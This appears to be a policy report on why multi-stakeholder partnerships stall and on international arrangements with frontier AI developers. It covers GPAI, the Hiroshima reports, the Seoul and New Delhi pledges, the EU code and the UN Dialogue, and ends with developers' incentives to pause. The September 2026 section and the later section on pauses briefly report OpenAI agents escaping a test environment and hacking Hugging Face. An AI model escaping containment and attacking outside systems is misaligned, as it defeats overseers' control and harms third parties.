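Respondents rated helpful factors and difficulties from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("to a large extent"). They rated almost all the helpful factors highly, including trust, leadership and clear goals, so the survey doesn't show which of these matters most. Ratings of the difficulties varied more. The highest-rated were a lack of resources, governments' priorities, and partners who do little, which Wanner-Freyland and Miljand call inertia.

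Interviewees said that a shortage of money slows the work. Many grants are short-term, so staff spend much of their time applying for the next one. Restricted grants also leave little room to adapt. One interviewee thought half of a budget should be left free for changing circumstances, but said donors usually left about 2%. When elections brought in new governments halfway through the Good Growth Partnership, its money was already tied to particular activities, so it could not easily change direction.

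Elections disrupt partnerships even when the new government does not oppose them, because they add to the usual turnover of officials. One interviewee's partnership lost a strong supporter in a state-owned company when that person changed jobs after eight months. During an election campaign in Kenya, politicians interfered, false rumours spread, and people could no longer tell the projects from the politics. A change of government can also help, as an interviewee in Brazil reported.

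Partnerships often begin to stall because the partners don't normally work together. An interviewee from the Good Growth Partnership compared its start to an arranged marriage between organisations that usually compete. In another partnership, decisions needed everyone's agreement, so work moved only as fast as the least willing partner allowed. Companies also differed in what they stood to gain. In Indonesia, large Western firms were trying to do more about sustainability, but local firms faced less pressure from their government and investors and were less interested, so their private gain (G) in the participation condition was smaller.

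These accounts are plausible, but they don't show that a shortage of money makes partnerships stall. Wanner-Freyland and Miljand chose the four forest partnerships partly because these had sufficient resources. Complaints about money are also weak evidence, because people in almost any organisation would like a larger budget. Members of the Good Growth Partnership complained about money even though it had nearly $500 million in total funding.

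All four were also still active or had recently concluded, so the study describes what people find difficult in partnerships that work and has little direct evidence about partnerships that collapsed. Companies, funders and governments were less willing to talk than charities and international organisations, and none of the listed interviewees worked for a company. The evidence of corporate inertia therefore comes mainly from other partners, who may not know why a company held back.

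### Why removing a barrier may not be enough

Wanner-Freyland and Miljand distinguish challenges from critical barriers. Staff can work around a challenge, such as a slow approval process. A critical barrier, such as a hostile government, can stop a partnership even when everything else is going well. They argue that removing a barrier does not bring success. Even with a friendly government, the partners still have to do the work.

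Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a partnership needs enough money, government support and active partners, and has a 50% chance of getting each, independently of the others. The chance of having all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

If a donor guarantees the money, the chance of success doubles to 25%, but three out of four such partnerships will still fail. A donor who looks only at the failures may wrongly conclude that the money was wasted.

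It is therefore worth looking for the one thing that would stop the partnership before a convener improves everything else. If a ministry has to issue permits and refuses, better monitoring won't help. The nine conditions for success can serve as a list of things that might be missing.

The three problems in the study may not all be barriers in this strict sense. One interviewee said that a partnership can still get things done without ideal resources if the politics are favourable. That would make a moderate shortage of money a challenge rather than a barrier. A complete lack of money is different, because the partnership could not pay a secretariat.

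### Five strong and five weak energy partnerships

*Explaining Variation in the Effectiveness of Transnational Energy Partnerships* (Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann, 2011) examines the 46 energy partnerships in the Johannesburg sample. To find out what separates good partnerships from bad ones, it looks closely at the five that seemed most effective and five that operated with only modest results.

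They tested whether partnerships do better when they have formal structures and procedures, and whether they do better when they include powerful partners, meaning important companies and rich northern governments. They concluded that the degree of formal organisation mattered most, and that powerful partners could add to its effect.

Ten cases is a small sample, and cause and effect may run in both directions. A partnership that does well attracts money, which it can use to hire staff and write proper procedures. The comparison also leaves out partnerships that had stopped altogether, since even the weaker five were still operating.

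Respondents to Wanner-Freyland and Miljand's survey rated formal organisation well below the other helpful factors. But many of them had trouble understanding the term, and the researchers dropped the factor from their analysis, so the survey is not evidence against the energy study.

The two studies probably describe different stages in a partnership's life. Most of the Johannesburg partnerships seem never to have hired anyone, so building an organisation at all may have set the effective ones apart. The forest partnerships had already built organisations, and their remaining problems, such as elections and inflexible grants, were ones a secretariat can't solve alone.

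### Noel Kempff: a partnership that lost its government

Some partnerships fail long after they have built an organisation and produced results. Andonova and colleagues give two examples, the Noel Kempff project in Bolivia and the biodiversity institute INBio in Costa Rica. They describe both as "arrested development", a term from the political scientist Oran Young, and point out that both depended heavily on politics and markets.

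The Noel Kempff project started in late 1996 to earn carbon credits by protecting a forest. The Nature Conservancy and a Bolivian charity, Fundación Amigos de la Naturaleza (FAN), worked with the government and three energy companies: BP Amoco, American Electric Power and PacifiCorp. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Noel Kempff Mercado National Park*, the project had $9.6 million in initial funding and used $1.6 million of it to end logging rights on 2.1 million acres of state land. This land was added to an existing park of 1.8 million acres.

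The partners also committed to providing five communities at the edge of the park with health care, education, better water supply and transport, loans for small businesses, and legal help for indigenous people who wanted title to their land (Harvard Gazette, 2003). The article announced that the project would receive the first Roy Award at a ceremony in April 2003, where the keynote speaker would be the chairman of American Electric Power, one of the project's funders.

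The project may have been behind schedule before its political trouble began. At an even pace, it would have avoided almost 1.9 million tonnes of emissions by 2005, but it had verified only 1 million. Avoided emissions don't necessarily build up evenly, though.

The state owned the land, so the project faced a critical barrier once Evo Morales's government turned against selling the credits. The project's reputation abroad took longer to change. While diplomats were negotiating a climate agreement to take effect in 2013, the journalist Llana called the project perhaps the best current example of cooperation between rich and poor countries on climate change. She also saw it as a warning about what happens when the local community is not a full partner.

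FAN helped keep the project going for a few years after the energy companies left. Sardonis, in *Noel Kempff Mercado Climate Action Project*, attributes the failure to the political upheaval, disruptive changes in how the partnership was run, and poor engagement with people inside and outside it. But the project did help the communities obtain legal recognition and title to their ancestral lands.

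Sardonis recommends that partnerships build broad political contacts, set up funding that can outlast a change in leadership, and stay in touch with everyone affected during a crisis. The funding advice is sound but would not have been enough here. The park's endowment outlasted the partners, but the government still would not sell carbon credits.

### INBio: a partnership that waited for a market

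Costa Rica's government created INBio in 1989 to catalogue the country's species and raise money for conservation. The plan was to charge companies for access to biological samples and information, which they would search for useful chemicals, a practice called bioprospecting. Andonova and Piselli trace what happened next in *Governing Biodiversity and Clean Energy with Global Partners*.

The American drug company Merck signed a contract with INBio in 1991, and the institute became famous. Foreign governments and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, supported the catalogue. In 2000 INBio opened a nature park to earn money from tourists. By 2005 it had collected more than 3.5 million specimens from about 23,000 species, including about 2,000 new to science.

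INBio never received the steady income it expected from companies. By the late 2000s, no product based on Merck's samples had reached the market. Companies were also turning to synthetic compounds and digital genetic data, so they had less need for natural samples. INBio's founders had been so confident about bioprospecting that they did not immediately consider long-term alternatives.

Money from outside Costa Rica fell quickly between 2005 and 2013, starting in the year the main donors finished paying for the catalogue. INBio had apparently been relying on a project with an end date while it waited for a market to develop. It tried to earn more from the park and from environmental consulting, but these did not bring in enough. Its relations with the government also worsened, partly because critics thought it was not open about its work. In 2015 the government bailed out the institute and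 rescued its collection, but INBio's original structure ended.

INBio and Noel Kempff both depended on buyers, but fewer came than expected. According to Sardonis and Lee's *Partnerships under Pressure*, a common cause of trouble is that partners plan around an event or trend that does not occur. Early results can hide this problem. Five years after launch, INBio was building its catalogue and Noel Kempff had already enlarged its park, so both would probably have passed the test that researchers applied to the Johannesburg sample. The share of partnerships that eventually fail may therefore be higher than that test suggests.

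Andonova and Piselli compare INBio with a more successful partnership, the Amazon Region Protected Areas programme (ARPA). Brazil and its partners announced ARPA at the Johannesburg summit with the goal of protecting 10% of the Brazilian Amazon. By 2017 it covered 117 protected areas and about 15% of the region. Its partners created an endowment under an independent Brazilian fund manager so that funding would not depend entirely on the government of the day. In 2014 they added a transition fund, which is meant to be spent gradually on running costs while the government takes over, and the government is due to pay for everything by 2039.

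ARPA's founders therefore had a plan for who would pay after the donors left, and the plan did not require a new market. But ARPA's task was easier in one respect, because most of its protected areas are far from where farming destroys the forest fastest, so it avoided a direct conflict with large farming interests. It did not find a way for the protected areas to earn money locally. The endowment also could not remove the political risk, and cooperation became much less certain after Jair Bolsonaro became president in 2019.

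Andonova and Piselli attribute much of the difference to contracts. ARPA's partners agreed on specific but adjustable objectives, responsibilities and payment conditions. The Galápagos wind partnership took similar care, spending three years on its financial and administrative agreements and one year on construction. INBio had no shared long-term funding plan. Better contracts would probably have exposed INBio's problem sooner, but they could not have made drug companies want natural samples.

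### Early signs and remedies

Some partnerships have routines for dealing with trouble before it becomes serious. The Amazon Sustainable Landscapes Programme prepares for changes of government. It gives new officials a short introduction to the partnership, available in three languages. It also has a "champion" in each country, often a technical official who stays in the job after an election. The champion helps the secretariat contact the new minister and asks for someone to fill a place on the steering committee. The World Bank's country offices also help.

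Another response is to work with a different level of government. When Brazil's national government was unfavourable, the Good Growth Partnership made progress in the state of Tocantins. The same approach was much harder in western Bahia, where a powerful farmers' association was close to the national government. An interviewee recalled a state official saying that the association ran the area.

The table lists early signs of a stall, their likely causes, and what partnerships have done about them. The same sign can have several causes, so those listed are only a starting point. Evidence that the remedies work is limited, and much of it comes from people who used them.

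| Early sign | Likely cause | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|
| The partnership holds events, but none of them serves its stated goals | Nobody is responsible for the main task | Formal roles and procedures, which were linked to better results in the energy comparison |
| Staff spend more time on grant applications than on the work | Short grants for fixed activities | ARPA's endowment and transition fund; interviewees elsewhere asked for longer and more flexible grants |
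| Sales or fees stay far below the forecast | The expected market has not developed | INBio's park and consulting work, which did not earn enough |
| A ministry stops replying after an election | The partnership's contacts have left | A short introduction for new officials and a champion who stays in post |
| The national government turns against the goal | Political change | Work with a state or region, which succeeded in Tocantins but was difficult in western Bahia |
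| Partners attend meetings but take on no tasks | They don't trust each other or see what they would gain | Planning meetings in person, and a clear account of the benefit to each partner |
| Residents object to a project | The partners planned it without them | Early consultation, which led the Galápagos wind partnership to change its design |

A remedy also has to come in time. Costa Rica's government rescued INBio's collection only when it was too late to save the institute in its original form. Partners can reduce this risk by agreeing at the launch on what will trigger a review. Agreement is easier then because no one's job depends on the answer yet. For example, partners might decide that if sales income is less than half the forecast for two years running, the board must find another source of money or adopt a smaller goal.

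## What international bodies have tried with AI companies so far

Researchers judged the Johannesburg partnerships after more than five years. Most arrangements between international bodies and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are too new for a similar assessment. But we can already see what the developers have promised and which have stayed out.

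Most of these arrangements are forums or pledges. Few are partnerships in the strict sense, because governments and developers rarely set and pursue goals together.

| Arrangement | Convener | What a developer owes | Who checks | Who pays | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Canada and France; part of the OECD since 2024 | Nothing | Member governments approve the work | Member governments | A programme of governments, with outside advisers |
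| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | G7 and OECD | A public report, if it chooses to write one | Nobody | The OECD runs the website; companies write their own reports | A loose partnership |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Britain and South Korea | A published safety framework, which it must follow | Nobody officially | Each company | A pledge |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | India | Information on how people use AI, and tests in more languages | Nobody | Each company | A pledge |
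| EU code of practice, 2025 | European Commission | Documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, risk management | European Commission | Each company; the EU pays for enforcement | A way to comply with a law |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | UN General Assembly | Nothing | There is nothing to check | The UN, as organiser | A forum |

The Hiroshima framework comes closest to a partnership. It meets Schäferhoff and colleagues' broad definition because companies and the OECD deal with each other repeatedly under agreed rules. It fits Andonova's definition less well because governments wrote the underlying code and each company reports alone.

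### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2019, Canada and France proposed an AI equivalent of the UN's climate science panel to the other leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. Only the United States declined. It joined the following year, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the Trump administration wanted no association with climate change, so the planned "panel" became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

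The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started with 15 members in 2020 and had 29 by 2024. Only governments and the EU could be members, so frontier AI developers could not join, although people from companies could serve as experts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, hosted the secretariat in Paris. Separate research centres in Montreal and Paris organised the experts' work.

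Brookings traces GPAI's troubles to this structure, its funding and its mission. Canada and France controlled most of the substantive work through the two centres, so other members felt little ownership. To attract members, the founders had let them expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover. Governments also found it nearly impossible to fund a centre that belonged to another government.

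The experts thought their job was to recommend policy, but several governments, including the United States, wanted them only to produce practical tools for carrying out policies governments made elsewhere.

The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD to host GPAI's secretariat was due to expire in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended it by six months and asked a working group, initially of 18 members, to find a solution. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), the group gave members a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and merging GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. Members chose the merger in March 2024, and ministers announced it that July.

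The official reasons were lower costs, less duplication and easier entry for other countries. The OECD had been running separate secretariats for GPAI and its own AI programme. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the work. Members that don't contribute to that budget pay an annual fee, initially set at €20,000, down from €54,000.

GPAI went from a hosted partnership to a programme inside its host, in the terms used for WHO's partnerships. Science|Business (2024) called it "just another programme at the OECD", though countries outside the OECD can help make its decisions. Governments decide by consensus. Business representatives can speak in the main working body and sit on the steering group, but like trade unions and civil society groups, they have no vote.

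GPAI had 46 members after Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. At a meeting that month, ministers praised the merger and listed current projects, including a database of national policies and a study of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (GPAI 2026). Their statement contains no evidence that any government changed a policy because of this work. The merger has probably solved the budget problem. Brookings also expected it to clarify GPAI's mission, which is harder to confirm from the members' own account.

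### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023 the G7, under Japan's presidency, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who was applying the code. The OECD responded by launching a questionnaire in February 2025. Companies use it to describe how they identify risks, protect their systems, govern themselves, label AI-generated content and support safety research, among other topics (CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*).

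The OECD publishes companies' answers to the Hiroshima reporting framework in full and does not check them. It states on its website that listing a company neither endorses the company's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Hiroshima code of conduct. Unlike the UN Global Compact, the framework has no penalty for companies that stop reporting.

When the OECD launched its framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code, 13 companies promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists them all). Twelve had reported by late April 2025, and Amazon followed in October. This is a good record for a voluntary promise. The short, public list of names may have helped.

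The OECD received 25 reports in 2025 and had published 35 more for 2026 by late November. Of the organisations that reported in 2025, 16 reported again, including a Korean preparatory school. The growth came from 19 newcomers, most of which do not develop frontier models. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and the advertising company Criteo.

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google reported both times. Meta and xAI have never reported. Amazon had not filed a second report by late November, but its first was only 13 months old.

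Participation fell when the OECD sought reports from a wider range of organisations. In May 2026 it launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that develop models and those that only use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026), but only about 20 of them had a report on the website by late November. The French developer Mistral AI had pledged but not yet reported. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so some may still report, but reports that arrived after 1 September will miss its next review.

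OECD (2025) analysed the first reports and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The reports are useful, but the organisations are describing their own work, and an accurate description could still leave out a test that went badly.

A separate Brookings study of the first round, based on the reports, surveys and interviews, found that the exercise benefited participating companies internally, but that the flexible format made reports hard to compare and companies were unsure who the reports were for. It recommended stronger verification. Verification would be harder than in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, because there is no matching government figure against which to check a description of safety procedures.

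### The Seoul commitments

Governments have also collected promises from developers at a series of AI summits. The most demanding came from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired. Twenty companies eventually signed them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, define in advance which risks would be intolerable, and set out what it would do if a model reached or exceeded those limits. If the company could not bring the risk below them, it would not develop or release the model. The companies were to publish these safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

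By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other 12 had kept the easiest part of the promise, which was to publish.

Not all 12 of the published frameworks resulted from the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and the Seoul text drew on them, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out. At most nine companies therefore wrote their first framework after the summit, and some of those might have done so without it.

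*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

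The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter risk management. They took their standard partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this new. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because a company does not need decades of experience to state what it will do and when.

A company may have a good framework and not follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that outsiders often can't tell, and proposes that independent reviewers find out. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had by then promised to commission such reviews. Anyone can check online whether a framework exists, but a reviewer needs access to staff and internal records to see whether it affects decisions. The evidence on compliance is therefore strongest for the promise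 to publish a framework, which is the least important of the companies' promises.

### The New Delhi commitments

Developers promised much less at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), they agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and other matters. They also agreed to support tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists 11 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

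These steps are useful because a model that works well in English may give poor or unsafe answers in Hindi. But the commitments set no limit on what a company may build or release, so a developer gives up very little by signing. There does not yet seem to be an independent study of whether the companies have kept them. Such a study would be difficult because a company could publish almost any usage figures and claim to have complied.

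*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) says the summits have no central secretariat, no formal monitoring and no system for tracking promises from one host country to the next. Hickok and her co-authors come from organisations that want more influence for civil society, but this part of their criticism doesn't depend on that. Each host has little reason to spend its summit auditing earlier commitments rather than announcing its own. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

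### The EU's code of practice

The EU backs its voluntary code of practice for AI developers with a law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The code explains how to comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

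The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models whether or not they sign its code of practice. Companies that sign can use the code as a recognised way to show that they comply, while others have to convince the Commission by other means. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

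About two dozen companies signed the code at the start, none of them Chinese developers. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly on copyright.

The next table compares the code with the other arrangements. "Not named" means a developer is not on The Asia Group's list for New Delhi, which may be incomplete.

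| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Hiroshima reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 and 2026 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 and apparently 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 and 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 and 2026 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Not named | None, despite its pledge |
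| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Not named | None |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | Not named | None |

Meta signed both summit pledges, which nobody enforces, but refused to sign the code, which a regulator can use to judge a company's conduct. The participation condition would predict this, since signing the code probably has a higher cost of compliance (C), but one company's choice is weak evidence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both pledges and the code. They might have taken part without a legal threat, as firms with a lot to gain often do.

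The EU's AI Act therefore matters most for developers that don't join voluntary schemes. Meta has the same basic duties in Europe as its rivals, but the Hiroshima Process does not bind it. The Act's duties do not cover models kept off the EU market. It is too early to say whether the EU's code of practice has made any model safer, because by late 2026 the Commission had been able to fine developers for only a few months.

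The Seoul promises may still gain some legal force through legislation. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly treat companies' safety frameworks as a way to hold the companies accountable, and include the frameworks in reporting requirements. If so, a vague framework benefits a company more than it did in 2024, because a regulator would find it hard to show a breach.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

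In 2024, governments agreed to create the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as part of a UN agreement on digital technology, and the General Assembly set the Dialogue's rules in August 2025. The Dialogue was meant to give every country a say, because a few countries with large AI industries had shaped most of the existing AI rules. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first round.

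The chairs began consultations in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments' top priority was capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions), while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, according to a UN text published by IT-Online.

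The main session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), a civil society summary written around the time of the event, gives lower figures of about 2,200 participants and more than 100 countries.

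Companies had the same formal role as charities and universities. Once the UN had accredited and registered them, they could attend and contribute to the discussion. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, took part. Trade associations had already spoken at the consultations. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, used them to welcome the Dialogue as a place to build "shared understanding". In a joint statement in June, business groups asked governments to invest in energy and data centres and to widen access to data and computing power (AfICTA, *Joint Business Statement UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). These measures would help poorer countries use AI, and would also enlarge the market for it.

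The Dialogue produced no commitments. Its main result was an 18-page summary that the chairs released on 8 September. They observed "emerging convergence" on four points: AI has both promise and risks, closing gaps between countries requires investment, human rights and especially children's rights need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). A frontier AI developer could agree with all four points without changing its practices.

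That isn't necessarily a failure, because the General Assembly had asked for a discussion. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes agreement on anything specific harder. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority subjects.

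At a meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, participants complained that nobody could tell how their contributions had affected the outcome. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that international work on AI is multi-stakeholder in the sense that many groups take part, but governments still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out. His study predates the Geneva meeting but fits the participants' complaint well.

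The UN launched another body in Geneva the same week, the AI for Good Global Commission, and gave companies a larger role in it. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. It is meant to widen access to AI and build trust in it, and has no regulatory role. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that civil society groups protested that they had no seat. The commission could become a partnership if its members take on joint work, but so far it has mainly a prominent membership and a broad purpose.

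### September 2026 at the UN

The discussion became more urgent after July, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. On 21 September, Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries issued a declaration on frontier AI, which the leaders of Finland and Norway had initiated. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

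Singapore, the EU and other nations want UN members to explore creating an international institution to set standards and help verify that developers meet them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The institution would also bring governments together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability. Under the proposal, companies would have to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

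The declaration is a statement by governments, so no developer has agreed to it. The United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based, did not sign. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India, which have all played a leading part in the summits, the G7 process or GPAI, were not among the first signatories either. Other countries can still sign.

Two days later, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. At the meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and a rapid system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify them (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for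 stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

The meeting was a briefing and placed no duties on either company, but it exposed the main political obstacle. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international discussion of AI must not "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The two countries did reach a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents around the same time. Without American support, the kind of international institution the declaration describes would have little authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the heads of both companies had just asked for common standards.

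## How frontier AI developers' incentives differ, and what a partnership with them would need

A partnership on AI safety may have to ask companies to slow down, which earlier partnerships rarely did. Refiners kept selling petrol after they removed the lead, vaccine makers sold more doses, and mining firms kept operating while they published their payments to governments.

### Six points of comparison

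| | Fuel refiners | Vaccine makers | Oil and mining firms | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | Low: a national ban applied to every seller at once | Low: a late entrant could still sell | Low: publishing payments does not hold up a mine | High: rivals are often only months apart |
| Who pays | Drivers and refiners for the fuel, donors for the campaign | Donors and recipient governments | Governments for reporting, often with donors' help | Mostly the developers themselves |
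| Does it touch the core product? | Yes, but only one additive | Yes, by selling more of it | No, only the accounts | Yes: what a company trains and when it releases it |
| Who can observe compliance? | Anyone with a laboratory | People who count doses and survey households | An auditor who compares two sets of figures | For much of it, only people with access to the company |
| Firms needed | Many, but each government could act alone | Two at first, for the pneumococcal vaccine | Dozens in some countries | Perhaps ten, in two rival countries |
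| Government backing | National bans | Purchase money that the World Bank guaranteed | Disclosure laws in several large markets | A law in the EU, a voluntary accord in the United States |

The largest difference is how much a delay can hurt a developer's competitive position. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

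Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, and investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), though the company had gone public only that month and its share price was unsteady.

Compliance is also harder to observe. Anyone can test a released model, just as they can test a litre of petrol. But a safety partnership would also need to know how the company trained the model and used it before release, and what warnings its staff saw. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes such decisions as largely beyond public oversight.

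The small number of frontier developers should make a partnership easier. The brief reports that industry developed nearly 90% of the most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier, and that few firms have the capital and infrastructure to build frontier systems. People disagree about how many of these firms matter. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and others will struggle to catch up. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. The table's estimate of ten covers the main American developers and several Chinese ones.

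In the earlier cases, important governments wanted the result. African governments had declared they would give up leaded petrol, and donors wanted children vaccinated. Governments are much less sure that they want slower AI. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* describes a 2025 policy under which the Trump administration would act to keep government from slowing innovation. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto recounts that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development.

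### The participation condition with a larger loss

In the earlier example, a firm's private gain (G) was 6, its cost of complying (C) was 4 and its loss if no rival joined (L) was 5, so it joined once the partnership covered 60% of its rivals' business. A second example, for an AI developer, assumes that delay makes L four times as large and that G and C are unchanged. These numbers are also invented.

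With L = 20, the firm joins if

6 − 4 − 20(1 − s) ≥ 0,

so s must be at least 0.9.

| Share of rivals' business inside (s) | Competitive loss, 20(1 − s) | Net result of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −18 |
| 0.6 | 8 | −6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +2 |

A 90% threshold is even stricter when there are few firms. If a developer has five rivals of equal size and four have joined, s is only 0.8, and the developer still loses 2 by joining. One holdout is therefore enough to keep everyone else out, whereas in an industry with hundreds of small firms, one holdout would barely change s.

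But L depends on what the partnership asks for. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time and gives rivals almost nothing. If L is 2 or less, a firm with these values of G and C joins even when nobody else has. The same developer can therefore agree readily to disclosure but be very reluctant to slow down. If this is right, developers should make undemanding promises on their own, and should make demanding ones short-term or conditional on what their rivals do.

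### What developers have promised and done

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy fits the prediction closely. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, both from that month, report that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The earlier pledge applied whatever competitors did, but the new policy makes pausing depend on how much the company would lose by it.

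Later events fit less well, because both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training without waiting for their rivals. In July, both companies endorsed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks (Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, announced a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

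In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access", coordination among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

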